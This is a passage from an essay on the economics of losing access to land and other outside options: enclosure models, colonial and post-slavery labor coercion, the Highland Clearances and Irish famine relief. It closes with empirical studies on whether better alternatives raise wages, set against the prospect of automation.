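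Okonkwo and Quaas studied a more generous policy, in which everyone receives an equal share of the rent. The poor may still end up worse off, because people who never used the resource also get a share. In the land example, dividing the rent of 44.4 among the ten original workers would give each about 4.4. Those who stayed would then have 11.1 in wages and rent, more than the 10 they had before enclosure. If twenty people shared the rent, those who stayed would have 8.9.

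In Okonkwo and Quaas's model, which allows for the recovery of fish stocks, the outcome depends on how productive the resource is. With one set of values, enclosure lowers the income of the poorest users from 0.50 to 0.44. If the harvesting method is twice as productive and the environment can support twice as many fish, enclosure raises their income from 0.44 to 0.68. These figures leave out the lean years while stocks recover. With those years included, the poor gain only if the resource is very productive and people value future income nearly as much as present income.

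The evidence from fisheries is also mixed. A 2011 review of ten privatized fisheries, cited by Quaas and Stoeven (2013), found that crew incomes and employment rose in some and fell in others. Enclosure probably did less for conservation on English commons, which overgrazing does not seem to have ruined.

### When one enclosure leads to the next

Enclosure can also help workers if it makes the land much more productive. *A Model of Enclosures* (Baker and Conning, 2026) studies how large the improvement has to be. In the model, each piece of open land has a potential owner who can enclose it at a cost. Enclosure multiplies the output from a given amount of land and labor by a factor θ, so a θ of 2 means the same land and labor produce twice as much.

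Workers on open land receive everything it produces. Once all the land is private, they receive only the labor share, which is two thirds in Baker and Conning's illustrations. Without compensation, they gain only if two thirds of the new output is more than all of the old output, which requires enclosure to raise productivity by more than half (θ > 1.5). The main estimates of how much English enclosure raised output are below this level.

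The same threshold determines whether one enclosure makes the next more profitable. Suppose each plot of common land supports ten workers, who together produce 100 and get 10 each. The table applies Baker and Conning's formulas to two cases.

| | Enclosure adds nothing (θ = 1) | Enclosure doubles productivity (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on the first enclosed plot | 3 | 24 |
| Rent from the first enclosed plot | 15 | 119 |
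| Rent per plot when all land is private | 33 | 67 |
| Wage when all land is private | 6.7 | 13.3 |

If enclosure doesn't raise productivity, the first owner keeps only about three of the ten workers, and the others crowd onto the remaining commons. As more owners enclose, incomes on the commons fall and people accept lower wages, which makes the next enclosure more profitable. If enclosing a plot costs 20, nobody wants to be first, because the first owner would collect only 15 in rent. But if everyone expects the others to enclose, everyone encloses and collects 33. A small change in population or expectations can set off a rush to claim land. The enclosures cost 20 per plot and add no output, while wages fall by a third.

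If enclosure doubles productivity, the first owner hires 24 workers and draws people away from the commons. Those who remain there have more land each, so their outside option improves. Later owners then have to pay more, which makes each enclosure less profitable than the last. At a cost of 80 per plot, enclosure would begin but stop before covering all the land. Owners can enclose too little land because they ignore the benefit of higher wages to workers.

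A single owner with the right to enclose all the land would not have to wait for others to enclose. If enclosure cost 20 and did not raise productivity, this owner would enclose everything at once. If enclosure cost 50 and doubled productivity, separate owners would enclose all the land, but a single owner would leave some of it open to keep wages from rising.

Baker and Conning also allow for communities that control who may use the commons, as English villages did. Good management makes a common more valuable, but it can also make enclosure more tempting if the new owner doesn't have to compensate the users. The effect on workers depends on who received the income from the common. If ordinary households received it, productivity still has to rise by more than half for workers to gain. If chiefs or landlords kept it, workers had less to lose, so they can gain from a smaller rise.

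Mexico's land reforms of the 1990s provide some evidence that people stay on land partly to keep their claim to it. The reforms gave households ownership certificates, so they no longer had to farm the land to keep it. Households with certificates were 28 percent more likely to have a member who had migrated, according to a 2015 study that Baker and Conning cite. But these households became owners, so their experience cannot show how people fare when someone else takes the land.

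### If the owner no longer needs workers

These models assume that the owner still wants to hire, which is the assumption that matters most for automation. Workers who lose the commons can fall back on a wage because each of them adds something to the owner's output. In Baker and Conning's model, owners of enclosed land always employ people, and better technology raises the value of both labor and land. Neither has to be true when machines replace workers.

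In the first example, private ownership reduced the workers' gain from 50 to 22.2. Suppose a machine can do one worker's job at a cost of 3. The owner will not pay anyone more than that, so only three people take jobs. The workers' gain falls to 4.5, while the owner's rent rises to about 72. As the machine's cost approaches zero, the workers' gain disappears and the rent approaches 100. If the land had stayed open and people had worked it as before, they would still be gaining 50. Losing access to the land therefore reduces their gain by 27.8 when the owner needs their labor, and by 50 when the owner does not. This calculation holds their other job prospects constant, but automation could reduce those too.

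Higher output may not make up for the loss. If workers once received everything the land produced and the labor share falls to a tenth, output must rise more than tenfold for them to end up better off. If the share falls to zero, no increase in output will help them unless they own part of the land or machines, or receive some of the income another way. The argument that workers could retreat to a no-AI zone and produce as they did before holds only if they still have land to work.

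## Why did landowners and governments close off other ways to live?

Landowners and governments have taken away people's ability to live without an employer for two main reasons. Some needed workers, but people who could support themselves would not accept the wages on offer. Others wanted the land and had little use for the people living on it. These motives often went together, but automation can replace an owner's workers without making the owner want less land.

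### Making settlers work for wages

In the early nineteenth century, British investors in Canada and Australia complained that they could not keep employees. Land was so cheap that a new arrival could work for a short time, save a little and start a farm. Edward Gibbon Wakefield, an English promoter of colonies, argued in *A View of the Art of Colonization* (1849) that governments should stop giving land away and sell it at a "sufficient price". The only purpose of this price was "to prevent labourers from turning into landowners too soon."

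Critics taunted Wakefield for never saying what the price of land should be. Wakefield replied that it depended on how long laborers ought to work for others, how quickly they could save, and how much land they needed to live on. Suppose a laborer can save £10 a year, and the government wants everyone to work for wages for four years. If a family needs 50 acres, the right price is 16 shillings an acre, which makes the farm cost £40, or four years' savings. If 10 acres are enough, as Wakefield thought they were in Trinidad, the price has to be £4 an acre.

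Wakefield saw this plan as a replacement for slavery, which had been the usual answer to scarce labor in colonies. One farm in Tasmania employed 70 laborers at once, nearly all of them convicts whom the government had assigned to the owner. Wakefield knew of about fifty similar farms on the island but none in British North America, where most farmers had to do much of the work themselves.

Wakefield also imagined what would happen in England if a chemist found a way to turn the sea into cheap farmland. Poverty would disappear and wages would rise to American levels. Employers would then complain of a labor shortage, and Parliament would probably pass a law to make land more expensive. Wakefield meant this as an argument for the sufficient price, but it also describes how employers could respond to any invention that let ordinary people support themselves.

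In *Capital Volume One*, Marx praised Wakefield for revealing that employers in Europe could take for granted a supply of people who had to work for someone else. Marx retold Wakefield's story of Thomas Peel, who brought £50,000 worth of supplies and equipment and 300 working-class men, women and children to the Swan River colony in Western Australia. The workers soon left, and Peel had no servant to fetch water from the river. Without people who had to work for him, his tools and seeds were useless as capital. Marx concluded that capital is "a social relation between persons". He called Wakefield's sufficient price for land a ransom that workers paid for permission to stop working for wages.

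Swan River is a weak test of this idea, because the colony had other problems. Peel arrived too late to claim the land set aside for the venture, and much of the soil was poor. Wakefield's plan was also hard to carry out. Canada and New South Wales had already given away so much land that a price on the rest made little difference. Marx added that the policy mainly diverted emigrants to the United States, where land was still cheap.

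### Free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work

The economist Evsey Domar explained why cheap land could lead to forced labor in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). He began with Russia, where from the late fifteenth century the government in Moscow fought long wars and could not pay its soldiers from taxes alone. It gave them estates and expected them to live on what peasants produced. But Russia was conquering huge areas of fertile land, and peasants moved there. Landowners competed for the peasants who remained. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to leave. Peasants had been free before 1550, and a century later they were serfs.

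Suppose good land is so plentiful that a peasant family can produce 10 wherever it settles. One more family on an estate also adds 10, so the average and marginal products of labor are the same. A landowner has to offer the family 10 to hire it, which leaves him nothing. Giving landowners legal title to all the land does not help them much, because they still have to compete for scarce workers. But if the family cannot leave and can survive on 5, the owner can take the other 5. Russian serfs must have produced much more than they needed, since many survived while working for themselves half the time or less.

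Domar concluded that a society can have any two, but not all three, of free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who do not work. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, and most farms there were small enough for a family to run. Russia had plentiful land and idle landowners, so its peasants lost their freedom. Where population growth made land scarce, as in Western Europe by 1300, landowners could live on rent from free tenants.

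The hypothesis explains why landowners would want forced labor, but not whether they would get it. The Black Death killed a large part of England's population after 1348 and left much more land per survivor, yet serfdom did not return. Domar admitted that the hypothesis could not explain this without taking politics into account. Landowners may have been divided, since those who had lost the most tenants would have gained from letting peasants move.

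Better evidence comes from within a single society. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right*, studied 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, in 1757. Landlords demanded more forced labor where there was more land per worker, although the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. Because all these villages already had serfdom, the result doesn't explain why serfdom began.

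### When better alternatives reduce coercion

The Black Death and Russian serfdom suggest that a shortage of workers can lead to either more freedom or less. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model that explains both outcomes. In the model, an employer can spend money on "guns", which stand for guards, threats, friendly courts and anything else that makes refusing a job worse for a worker. A worker who refuses gets the value of their outside option minus the harm the employer has prepared to inflict. A worker who accepts decides how hard to work, and the employer pays only if the work succeeds.

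The threat saves the employer money because a worker with more to fear from refusing will accept a smaller payment. The more often the employer has to pay, the more the threat saves. If the worker succeeds nine times out of ten, making refusal worse by 1 saves the employer 0.9 on average, compared with 0.5 if the worker succeeds half the time. Employers therefore use the most force on people they want to work hard.

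In the model, employers use less force on workers with better alternatives, even though those workers are harder to keep. A worker with good alternatives has to be paid more for each success, which makes hard work expensive for the employer. The employer therefore settles for less effort, and force then saves less money. Workers with good alternatives have more to fall back on and also face weaker threats.

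However, a labor shortage also reduces total output and so raises its price. Each worker's effort is then worth more to the employer, which encourages coercion. Whether coercion rises overall depends on whether the shortage raises the value of a successful worker's output more than it raises the worker's outside option. For example, employers use more force if the value of output rises by 10 and the outside option by 4, and less if the numbers are reversed.

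Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is why Western and Eastern Europe took different paths. In the west, peasants could escape to towns, so a smaller population greatly improved their alternatives. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and it sold grain to the west at good prices. Landlords there had more to gain from keeping peasants at work, and serfdom spread. This explanation is plausible, but the model does not test it.

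The model also does not explain when employers can persuade a government to pass laws that close off workers' alternatives. If employers control the government, a sudden improvement in those alternatives can lead to such laws.

### The Caribbean after emancipation

Former slaves in Britain's Caribbean sugar colonies became fully free on August 1, 1838. In many colonies, half or more of them had left the plantations by early fall. Many came back because they couldn't find other work, but wages still rose sharply. Planters controlled the local legislatures, courts and police, and by 1848 they had brought wages back down.

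*Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015) describes how planters and governments did this after emancipation. Workers usually lived in cottages on the estate and grew food on nearby plots. Planters could evict anyone who refused to work long hours at harvest, and could destroy their crops. Governments kept public land off the market or sold it only in large lots, and some banned former slaves from pooling money to buy an estate. Governments also often taxed small farms more than large ones. Local magistrates treated trespass as theft, so a person could go to jail for setting foot on an abandoned plantation. Several colonies also paid to bring in indentured workers from India, who had to work for a fixed number of years.

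None of these measures made sugar production more efficient. They paid because they weakened workers' outside options.

The researchers tested this explanation on 14 colonies between 1838 and 1913, using wages, prison records and exports from annual government reports. Sugar prices fell by three quarters over this period, but wages had almost no relationship to them, even though planters should have needed fewer workers and paid them less as prices fell. The researchers argued that falling prices also weakened the planters, who could no longer afford to keep people off the land or dominate the government.

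To separate these effects, they used sugar's share of each colony's exports as a measure of the planters' power. The table shows what their estimates imply for the whole period, with wage changes converted to percentages.

| What happened to sugar | Effect of lower sugar prices on wages | Effect of weaker planters on wages | Combined effect | Change in imprisonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It remained the main export | −21% | none | −21% | none |
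| Its share fell by about half | −21% | +27% | about zero | −29% |
| It disappeared | −21% | +55% | +22% | −54% |

Something else, such as a better local government, could have both weakened planters and raised wages. To check for this, the researchers looked at how much of each colony's land suited sugar cane and when hurricanes struck, since planters could control neither. Estimates based only on these natural differences were about the same. In the Virgin Islands, hurricanes destroyed plantations that were not worth rebuilding, and former slaves began raising livestock. Within 20 years, wages there had almost tripled relative to those in Barbados, where planters still held nearly all the land.

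Geography mattered in other colonies too. According to VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options*, plantations owned more than 95 percent of Barbados before emancipation, while 70 percent of St. Vincent was public land, much of it in hills fertile but unsuitable for sugar. Former slaves in St. Vincent settled there with or without permission. Former slaves in Barbados had nowhere to go, since the law also stopped them from moving to other islands.

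The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The VoxEU article on later results from the same project estimates that halving the plantations' power raised wages by 60 percent, more than twice the effect in the earlier version. It attributes about three quarters of the increase to less coercion. UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the project, *An Early Episode of How Corporate Profits Shaped Labor Markets*, reports that wages rose 38 percent more in Grenada, where cocoa replaced sugar, than in Barbados. The measure of coercion is also rough, because the prison figures include people jailed for ordinary crimes. In Grenada, though, two thirds of court cases between 1850 and 1890 concerned matters such as trespass and labor contracts.

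Changes in export crop prices could also have the opposite effect on coercion. Dippel and colleagues cite a study of Puerto Rico between 1849 and 1874, when the law forced people without land to work for landowners. Landowners became more coercive when coffee prices rose. This fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's prediction that employers use more force when labor is worth more to them.

### Taxes and land reserves in Africa

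British settlers in eastern and southern Africa faced people who already had land and could feed themselves. Seizing all of the land would have been difficult, so colonial governments seized some of it and imposed taxes. Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, began collecting a tax on each hut in 1894, and Kenya's colonial government introduced one in 1901. Once governments demanded cash, even a family that grew all its own food needed to earn money.

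People who can pay a tax by selling crops do not have to take a job to pay it. The economist Giovanni Arrighi argued in 1970 that many Africans in Rhodesia sold crops at first, supplying food to mines and towns. They turned to wage labor in larger numbers after the government had moved them away from good land and markets and subsidized white farmers. The Land Apportionment Act of 1930 assigned about half of Southern Rhodesia to Europeans, who made up less than 5 percent of the population.

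Colonial governments also needed revenue, so a hut tax alone does not prove that they wanted to push people into jobs. The evidence is clearer in Kenya, where Lord Delamere, the settlers' most prominent leader, told an official inquiry into the labor supply in 1912–13 that employers would never have enough workers if every African had enough land to live on. The government reserved much of the fertile highlands for Europeans. Many Africans stayed there as tenants, but from 1918 the law required them to work for the landowner for at least 180 days a year.

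South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 barred Black South Africans, about two thirds of the population, from buying or renting land outside reserves that covered about 7 percent of the country. Before the act, many Black families had farmed white-owned land as sharecroppers, keeping part of the harvest instead of earning a wage. White farmers who wanted laborers disliked this arrangement because it gave Black families another way to live. The act banned new sharecropping agreements in most of the country, and many families had to become servants on the farms or leave with their animals.

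The sociologist Harold Wolpe argued in 1972 that the reserves helped mining companies pay less, even though they left people with some land. A miner's family grew part of its own food, so the company could offer a wage too low to support the whole family. This is possible when plots are too small to live on, because families then cannot refuse work and must compete for jobs with everyone else in the same position.

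### The Black Codes and the closing of the open range

When the American Civil War ended in 1865, many former slaves in the South hoped to farm their own land. Most never received any, although the Cherokee Nation let its freedpeople claim land. Southern legislatures quickly passed the Black Codes to keep freedpeople working for white landowners. Mississippi required them to show written proof of a home or job every January and banned them from renting farmland outside towns. Sheriffs could arrest people without work as vagrants and hire them out to anyone who paid their fines. In South Carolina, a Black person who wanted to work as anything other than a farmer or servant needed a license costing up to $100 a year.

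Federal officials suspended many of these laws within months, and Congress passed a civil rights act in 1866. But white Democrats regained control of southern governments in the 1870s and passed new vagrancy laws that did not mention race. These laws made it harder for people to live without a job, and some states also made it harder to find a better one by making it a crime to hire away another employer's workers.

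Changes in fence laws were less obviously about labor. In most of the South, anyone could let cattle and hogs graze on unfenced land, and farmers had to fence their crops to keep animals out. Poor families, Black and white, could therefore keep livestock without owning pasture. Beginning in the 1870s, many counties instead required owners to fence in their animals, which left people without land nowhere to graze them.

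Historians disagree about the purpose of these laws. Steven Hahn argued in a 1983 book on Georgia that large landowners used them to make poor farmers more dependent. In 1993, Shawn Kantor and Morgan Kousser replied that fencing animals was cheaper than fencing every field, especially once wood had become scarce. Both could be right, because a change can save money overall and still leave a poor family unable to keep a cow, as with English enclosure. Landowners could benefit from cheaper labor even if that was not their aim.

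### The Highland Clearances

In the Scottish Highlands, many landlords came to want fewer people on their estates. From the late eighteenth century, sheep farmers from farther south offered much higher rents than existing tenants could pay. A sheep farm needed a lot of land but only a few shepherds. Most tenants had no long lease, so landlords could remove them without an act of Parliament.

The best-known clearances took place between 1807 and 1821 on the Sutherland estate, which covered more than a million acres. Its managers moved people from fertile inland valleys to the coast, where the land was poor. The BBC reports that the new breeds of sheep first arrived in 1808 and numbered 118,000 in Sutherland by 1820. The estate expected the people it moved to become fishermen or work in industries such as the brickworks at Brora, though few had any training. Some emigrated instead. Patrick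 Sellar, who carried out some of the evictions, rented a large sheep farm on the cleared land.

Landlords on the west coast and in the Hebrides changed their minds about whether they wanted people on their land. During the wars with France, they made large profits from kelp, the ash of burned seaweed, which was used to make soap and glass. Producing it took a great deal of labor, so landlords divided their land into crofts, farms too small to support a family without other work. Many of them also supported the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which improved conditions on emigrant ships but made the journey too expensive for many poor people.

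After the wars, cheaper materials replaced kelp, and its price collapsed. Landlords no longer needed the workers they had tried to keep, and sheep would bring in more than the crofters' rents. When blight ruined the potato crop from 1846, some landlords also feared having to support starving tenants. In 1851 John Gordon of Cluny, who owned South Uist and Barra, shipped more than 1,500 people to Canada, some of them against their will. Other displaced Highlanders went to Australia or to Lowland towns such as Glasgow.

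Many who stayed had crofts too small to live on. The journalist Alexander Mackenzie argued in 1877 that creating more crofts would only spread this poverty. The land campaigner John Murdoch replied that the crofts were too small because the sheep farms and deer-hunting estates were too large. The historian Ewen Cameron, in *Poverty, Protest and Politics*, regards Murdoch's reply as an early version of the argument crofters made in the 1880s.

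Protest spread in the early 1880s. Crofters on the Kilmuir estate in Skye refused to pay rent in 1881. A storm that November destroyed many fishing boats. In 1882, people in Braes kept grazing animals on Ben Lee, a hill their landlord wanted to lease as a sheep farm. They drove off the officers who came to enforce the law, and police from outside the Highlands had to fight their way in to make arrests. Newspapers in London and Ireland reported the clash as the Battle of the Braes.

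The dispute was small, but the government feared that Scotland would follow Ireland, where tenants were in open revolt against landlords. Highlanders in Glasgow, Edinburgh and London helped organize the crofters, and in 1883 the government appointed a commission under Lord Napier to investigate their complaints. Parliament then gave the vote to many more rural men in 1884–85, and crofters helped elect several members who supported them.

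The Crofters' Holdings Act followed in 1886, more than 60 years after the Sutherland estate had emptied its valleys. Landlords could no longer evict crofters who paid their rent and met certain conditions. Crofters could pass their land on to a relative, and received compensation for improvements if they gave it up. A new commission set fair rents, lowering many existing ones, and canceled much of the unpaid rent. However, the act did little to return land that landlords had already cleared, and it gave no holdings to people who had none.

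Crofters won these rights even though landlords had little need for their labor. The crofters still lived on the land, could withhold rent and had allies outside the Highlands, unlike the people whom landlords had already sent to Canada.

### Giving up land to get food in Ireland

In June 1847, during the Irish famine, Parliament allowed local officials to give food to people outside the workhouse. But it added a condition, proposed by William Gregory, a member of Parliament for Dublin, that anyone who occupied more than a quarter of an acre could not receive relief funded by local taxes until they gave up the rest.

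A quarter of an acre was not enough to feed a family. People who gave up their land could eat that winter, but they would have no crop of their own the next year, even if the potatoes recovered. Some refused and starved. After a family left, the landlord often tore down their house so that nobody could return. In 1848, officials decided that if a man kept his land, his wife and children could receive relief, but he still could not.

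Supporters of the rule said that relief should go only to people with nothing else to live on. The rule also suited landlords who wanted to combine small plots into larger farms or pasture. Landlords had to pay the local tax for relief on their smallest holdings, so keeping poor tenants had become expensive. The police recorded the permanent eviction of nearly 250,000 people between 1849 and 1854. The rule did not cause all of these evictions, since many families could not pay their rent after the crop failed, but it made clearing land easier because hungry tenants could give up their land without the landlord having to go to court.

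Relief thus improved a family's position for a few months but took away what it would need afterwards. English parishes had also attached harsh conditions to relief, but in Ireland the condition destroyed people's means of supporting themselves. A present-day program that makes people sell their home or land before receiving help can have the same effect on a smaller scale.

### If owners no longer need workers

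Automation would weaken the reasons for forcing people to work. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers use less force as a worker's output becomes less valuable. If machines could do a job more cheaply than it costs to feed a person, nobody would profit from making a person do it. Laws like Mississippi's or a price like Wakefield's would have no purpose for such jobs, but employers could still want them where human work remained valuable, such as in jobs that machines could not yet do.

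Domar described a similar change in societies whose populations grew until labor was worth little more than the food a worker needed. Owning people became pointless because free workers cost about the same and were less trouble. Land became valuable instead, and its owners could live on rent. Machines that could do any job would have the same effect as an endless supply of cheap workers. But people without land would be worse off than Domar's free peasants, who could earn enough to eat.

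An owner who wants workers has some reason to keep them alive and nearby, even while paying them badly. Planters in Barbados, for example, closed off the alternatives to plantation work but still needed people to harvest sugar. But an owner who wants only the land gains when its occupants leave, and gains more if the law would otherwise make the owner support them. The Highlands and Ireland therefore resemble full automation more closely than the Caribbean does, although Highland and Irish landlords still needed some tenants and shepherds.

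The comparison depends on machines making occupied land more valuable to someone else. Sheep did this in the Highlands, where landowners could collect more rent from sheep farming than from the many families the land had supported. Machines might do it by raising the value of sites for power plants, mines or factories, or by making it possible to farm without workers. If machines needed little land, or left plenty that nobody else wanted, owners would have less reason to clear people from it. Where owners did want the land, people who held it only by custom or on a short lease would be the easiest to remove.

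## Does a better outside option raise pay?

Landowners and governments who closed off other ways to make a living expected people to work for less. If they were right, pay should rise when people's alternatives improve. Economists have tested this by studying land grants, public jobs, unemployment benefits and cash payments. Better access to public jobs raised private wages in India, while more generous unemployment benefits barely changed wages in Austria.

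### Land for freedpeople in the Cherokee Nation

The Cherokee Nation, in what is now Oklahoma, allowed slavery and joined the Confederacy in 1861. After the war, the US government forced it to accept its former slaves as citizens. Any citizen could claim unused public land by fencing and using it, and could then sell it, borrow against it or leave it to their children. Freedpeople elsewhere in the South received almost no land. Both groups had left slavery with next to nothing, so later differences between them give a rough idea of how much the land helped.

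Miller (2010), in *Free Land and Black Property Ownership*, compared them using the Cherokee Nation's 1880 census and US census records. Most Cherokee freedpeople started out as sharecroppers, but many left within a season to set up their own farms.

| | Cherokee Nation | The South |
|---|---|---|
| Black male household heads who owned a farm, 1880 | 68% | 12% |
| Other male household heads who owned a farm, 1880 | 70% | 52% |
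| Average land owned by Black farmers, 1880 | 25 acres | 9 acres |
| Black male household heads who were laborers, 1880 | 27% | 48% |
| Adults in Black farming households that owned their home, 1900 | 90% | 28% |

The Nation's Black farmers had also built up more wealth in livestock, although the government had given them no animals. By 1900 more than 80 percent of Black male household heads in the Nation owned a farm, according to History News Network's *Cherokee Nation Policies after the Civil War Show that Reparations Work*. The Hoover Institution's *Forty Acres and (No) Mule Reduced Racial Inequality* (2022), a summary of Miller's research, reports that the Nation's Black farmers were more likely than Black southerners to plant fruit trees, which take years to bear fruit. Their children were also more likely to attend school. Black adults in the Nation had been less literate than those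 in the South, but had overtaken them by 1900.

More tolerant attitudes probably do not explain these differences. Cherokee leaders had not wanted to make their former slaves citizens, and in 1885 freedpeople told a US Senate committee that the Nation kept them from voting, treated them unfairly in court and gave them poor schools or none. However, besides receiving land, they had help from federal officials, who helped them get seed and tools and stopped other people from driving them off their claims.

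This help seems to have mattered a great deal. In 1866 Congress opened public land in five southern states to settlers, but only about 4,000 Black people had applied by October 1869. Applicants had to travel to a distant land office and often had to pay a surveyor to find their plot. Most had to supply their own tools, seed and animals, and enough food to last until the first harvest. Many of the farms failed. Three quarters of the Black applicants were in Florida, where officials had promised food to those who fenced their land in time. These settlers needed more than land to live independently, as did the English cottagers who received a small plot but lost the use of the village bull.

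Miller measured wealth rather than wages. The Nation had relatively few Black laborers, which may have helped those who still worked for others demand better pay, but the census did not record their earnings. The comparison is good evidence that land helps people who stop working for others, but it cannot show whether land also helps those who continue.

### Public jobs in India

India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme promises rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year. In practice, few people could get that many days, and officials often delayed their wages or stole part of them. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, the government tried to fix this by paying workers through bank accounts that required a fingerprint. It introduced the system across areas in random order, so researchers could compare areas that already had it with areas still waiting.

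The areas averaged more than 60,000 inhabitants each and had 19 million in total. Their size matters because a change that reaches only a few people in each place is unlikely to affect local wages. People already had a right to a job under the program, and the reform made that job easier to get and more reliably paid without changing the program's rules.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023), in *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs*, found that the earnings of households in India's workfare program rose by 14 percent and that poverty fell by 26 percent. About 86 percent of the extra income came from outside the program, mainly from private jobs. Wages rose by 10 percent in the program's busiest months. In *How reforming India's workfare programme raised private sector earnings*, published by Ideas for India, the researchers report that private employment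 among registered households rose by 20 percent, although critics had warned that public jobs would draw people away from private employers.

Higher wages usually lead employers to hire fewer people. The researchers' main explanation for the opposite result is that a few large landowners had been keeping wages low by limiting how many people they hired. Suppose each worker adds 20 to a landowner's output, and the wage needed to attract workers equals the number hired, so ten workers cost 10 each and eleven cost 11 each. Hiring the eleventh raises the wage bill from 100 to 121, which is 21 more for a worker who adds 20, so the landowner stops at ten.

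Now suppose a public program offers anyone a job at 14. The landowner can no longer hire anyone for less, so hiring fewer people no longer lowers the wage. Fourteen people are willing to work for 14, and each still adds 20, so the landowner hires all of them. Pay and employment both rise by 40 percent, while the landowner's profit falls from 100 to 84. But if the public job paid more than 20, the landowner would hire nobody.

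Several findings fit this explanation. Workers raised the lowest wage they said they would accept, and the return to owning land fell. Employment grew most in villages where a few people owned much of the land. Landowners had strongly opposed the program when it began, which would make sense if they expected it to raise wages.

The outside option may not account for the whole increase, though. Households with more money could spend more in local shops, and a government census found that employment in non-farm businesses rose by 49 percent. These businesses would have competed with landowners for workers. The experiment measures the combined effect on wages, so it cannot cleanly separate workers' ability to refuse low pay from the added demand for their labor.

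Public jobs also don't always increase private employment. Franklin and colleagues (2024) found that a public works program in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, raised private wages but reduced private employment. Economists would expect this where employers already compete for workers, because pay is closer to the value each worker adds.

### Unemployment benefits in Austria

Austria raised unemployment benefits in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001. Each reform gave larger increases to workers in some salary ranges than in others, by as much as 28 percent in 1985. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020) compared the later wages of employees who became eligible for higher benefits with those of employees whose benefits did not change. Austria suits this test because people who quit can also claim benefits, after waiting 28 days.

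Nash's formula predicts a large effect. When someone leaves a job, their outside option is a mixture of the benefits they receive while unemployed and the pay they get in their next job. Jäger and colleagues estimate that Austrian workers who left would spend 10.4 percent of their time afterwards on benefits. Other research suggests that workers get about a tenth of the surplus from their job, so β is about 0.1, and nine tenths of any improvement in the outside option should go into the wage. An extra dollar of benefits therefore adds about 9 cents to pay directly (0.9 × 0.104). But the worker's next employer would have to pay more too, which improves the outside option again. Including this feedback, the predicted increase is:

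(0.9 × 0.104) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.896) ≈ 0.48

That is 48 cents for each dollar of benefits, or 24 cents after allowing for people who do not claim benefits or who run out of them. The actual increase was less than 1 cent, and the researchers' preferred estimate rules out anything above 3 cents.

The evidence weighs against several other reasons why wages might not have responded. New employees' wages did not respond either, so employers' slowness to change the pay of existing staff is unlikely to explain the result. Surveys suggest that Austrians know what benefits they could get. Manufacturers pay on average over 20 percent more than the industry minimum wages that unions negotiate, which leaves room for individual raises. Even workers likely to spend a long time unemployed saw no effect on their wages.

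The outside option principle explains this better. Even with higher benefits, quitting is usually much worse than keeping a job, so a threat to quit is no more credible than before. Employees also cannot collect benefits while they are still employed and arguing for a raise. Higher benefits therefore give employees little extra bargaining power, though they do help people who lose their jobs.

The principle works less well for people hired while unemployed. They could live on benefits while negotiating, so higher benefits should have helped them hold out for higher pay. Yet their wages also responded much less than Nash's formula predicts. They may have worried that the employer would choose another applicant, or the employer may have set the wage in advance and refused to negotiate.

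Another possibility is that workers bargain using offers from rival employers rather than unemployment benefits. This could explain why existing employees gained nothing, but it fits less well for people coming out of unemployment, who often have no rival offer. No single theory of bargaining fits every group in the study well.

The study was also not designed to detect whether benefits raise pay across a whole market. It compared people who often worked in the same labor market, sometimes for the same firm. If higher benefits made workers scarcer and employers raised everyone's pay, wages would have gone up in both groups and the comparison would not have shown the increase. The Austrian results are therefore strong evidence about what happens between one worker and one employer, but weaker evidence about a change that affects an entire market.

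### Other jobs

For most employees, the realistic alternative to their job is another job. The effect of having better alternatives on pay is hard to measure because people with many job prospects may also be more skilled. *Outside Options in the Labor Market*, by Caldwell and Danieli, estimates German workers' alternatives from where similar workers had found jobs. A worker probably has more alternatives if people with the same skills and background work in many kinds of jobs and places than if nearly all of them work in a few jobs close to home.

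Caldwell and Danieli estimate that differences in outside options explain 20 percent of the earnings gap between German men and women. Women had fewer options mainly because commuting was harder for them, for example because they had less time for it. Two equally productive people in the same job could therefore earn different amounts because one can reach fewer employers. The estimate relies on a model of how workers and jobs match, so it is less direct evidence than an experiment.

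Caldwell and Harmon, in *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, used the fact that people often hear about jobs from former coworkers. When a Danish firm starts hiring, employees elsewhere who used to work with its staff are more likely to learn about the openings than equally skilled people without such ties. Caldwell and Harmon found that these employees were more likely to change jobs and that their wages grew faster. Better information about other jobs raised their pay even though they had not become more productive.

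Workers can't bargain with an alternative they don't know about, and many don't know what they could earn elsewhere. *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* compares what German employees think they could earn at other employers with estimates of what they would earn. Employees whose pay would change by 10 percent if they moved expected it to change by only 1 percent. They seem to assume that other employers pay about the same as their own, so people in low-paying firms underestimate what they could get. When the researchers told employees what similar workers earned, many changed their plans for finding a new job or asking for a raise.

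### Unconditional cash

Cash that people receive whether or not they work should in theory help them more in a wage dispute than unemployment benefits, because it keeps coming while they hold out. In the largest careful test in the United States, run by the nonprofit OpenResearch, 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas received $1,000 a month for three years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund the study. The recipients were between 21 and 40 years old and had an average household income of about $29,900, so the payments raised it by around 40 percent. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month.

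*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, updated September 2025) reports the results. Recipients worked one to two hours less per week than the comparison group, and the share who were working or looking for work was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by around 29 cents. People spent most of the extra free time on leisure and did not spend noticeably more time on child care or looking for work.

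Recipients did not get better jobs or higher pay. Detailed questions about working conditions showed no improvement, and the estimates rule out a wage increase of more than 60 cents an hour, which is about $1,200 a year for a full-time worker, or a tenth of the cash. Recipients who were out of work could afford to wait longer for a job, and they stayed out 0.8 months longer than the other group's average of 7.8 months, but they applied for fewer jobs.

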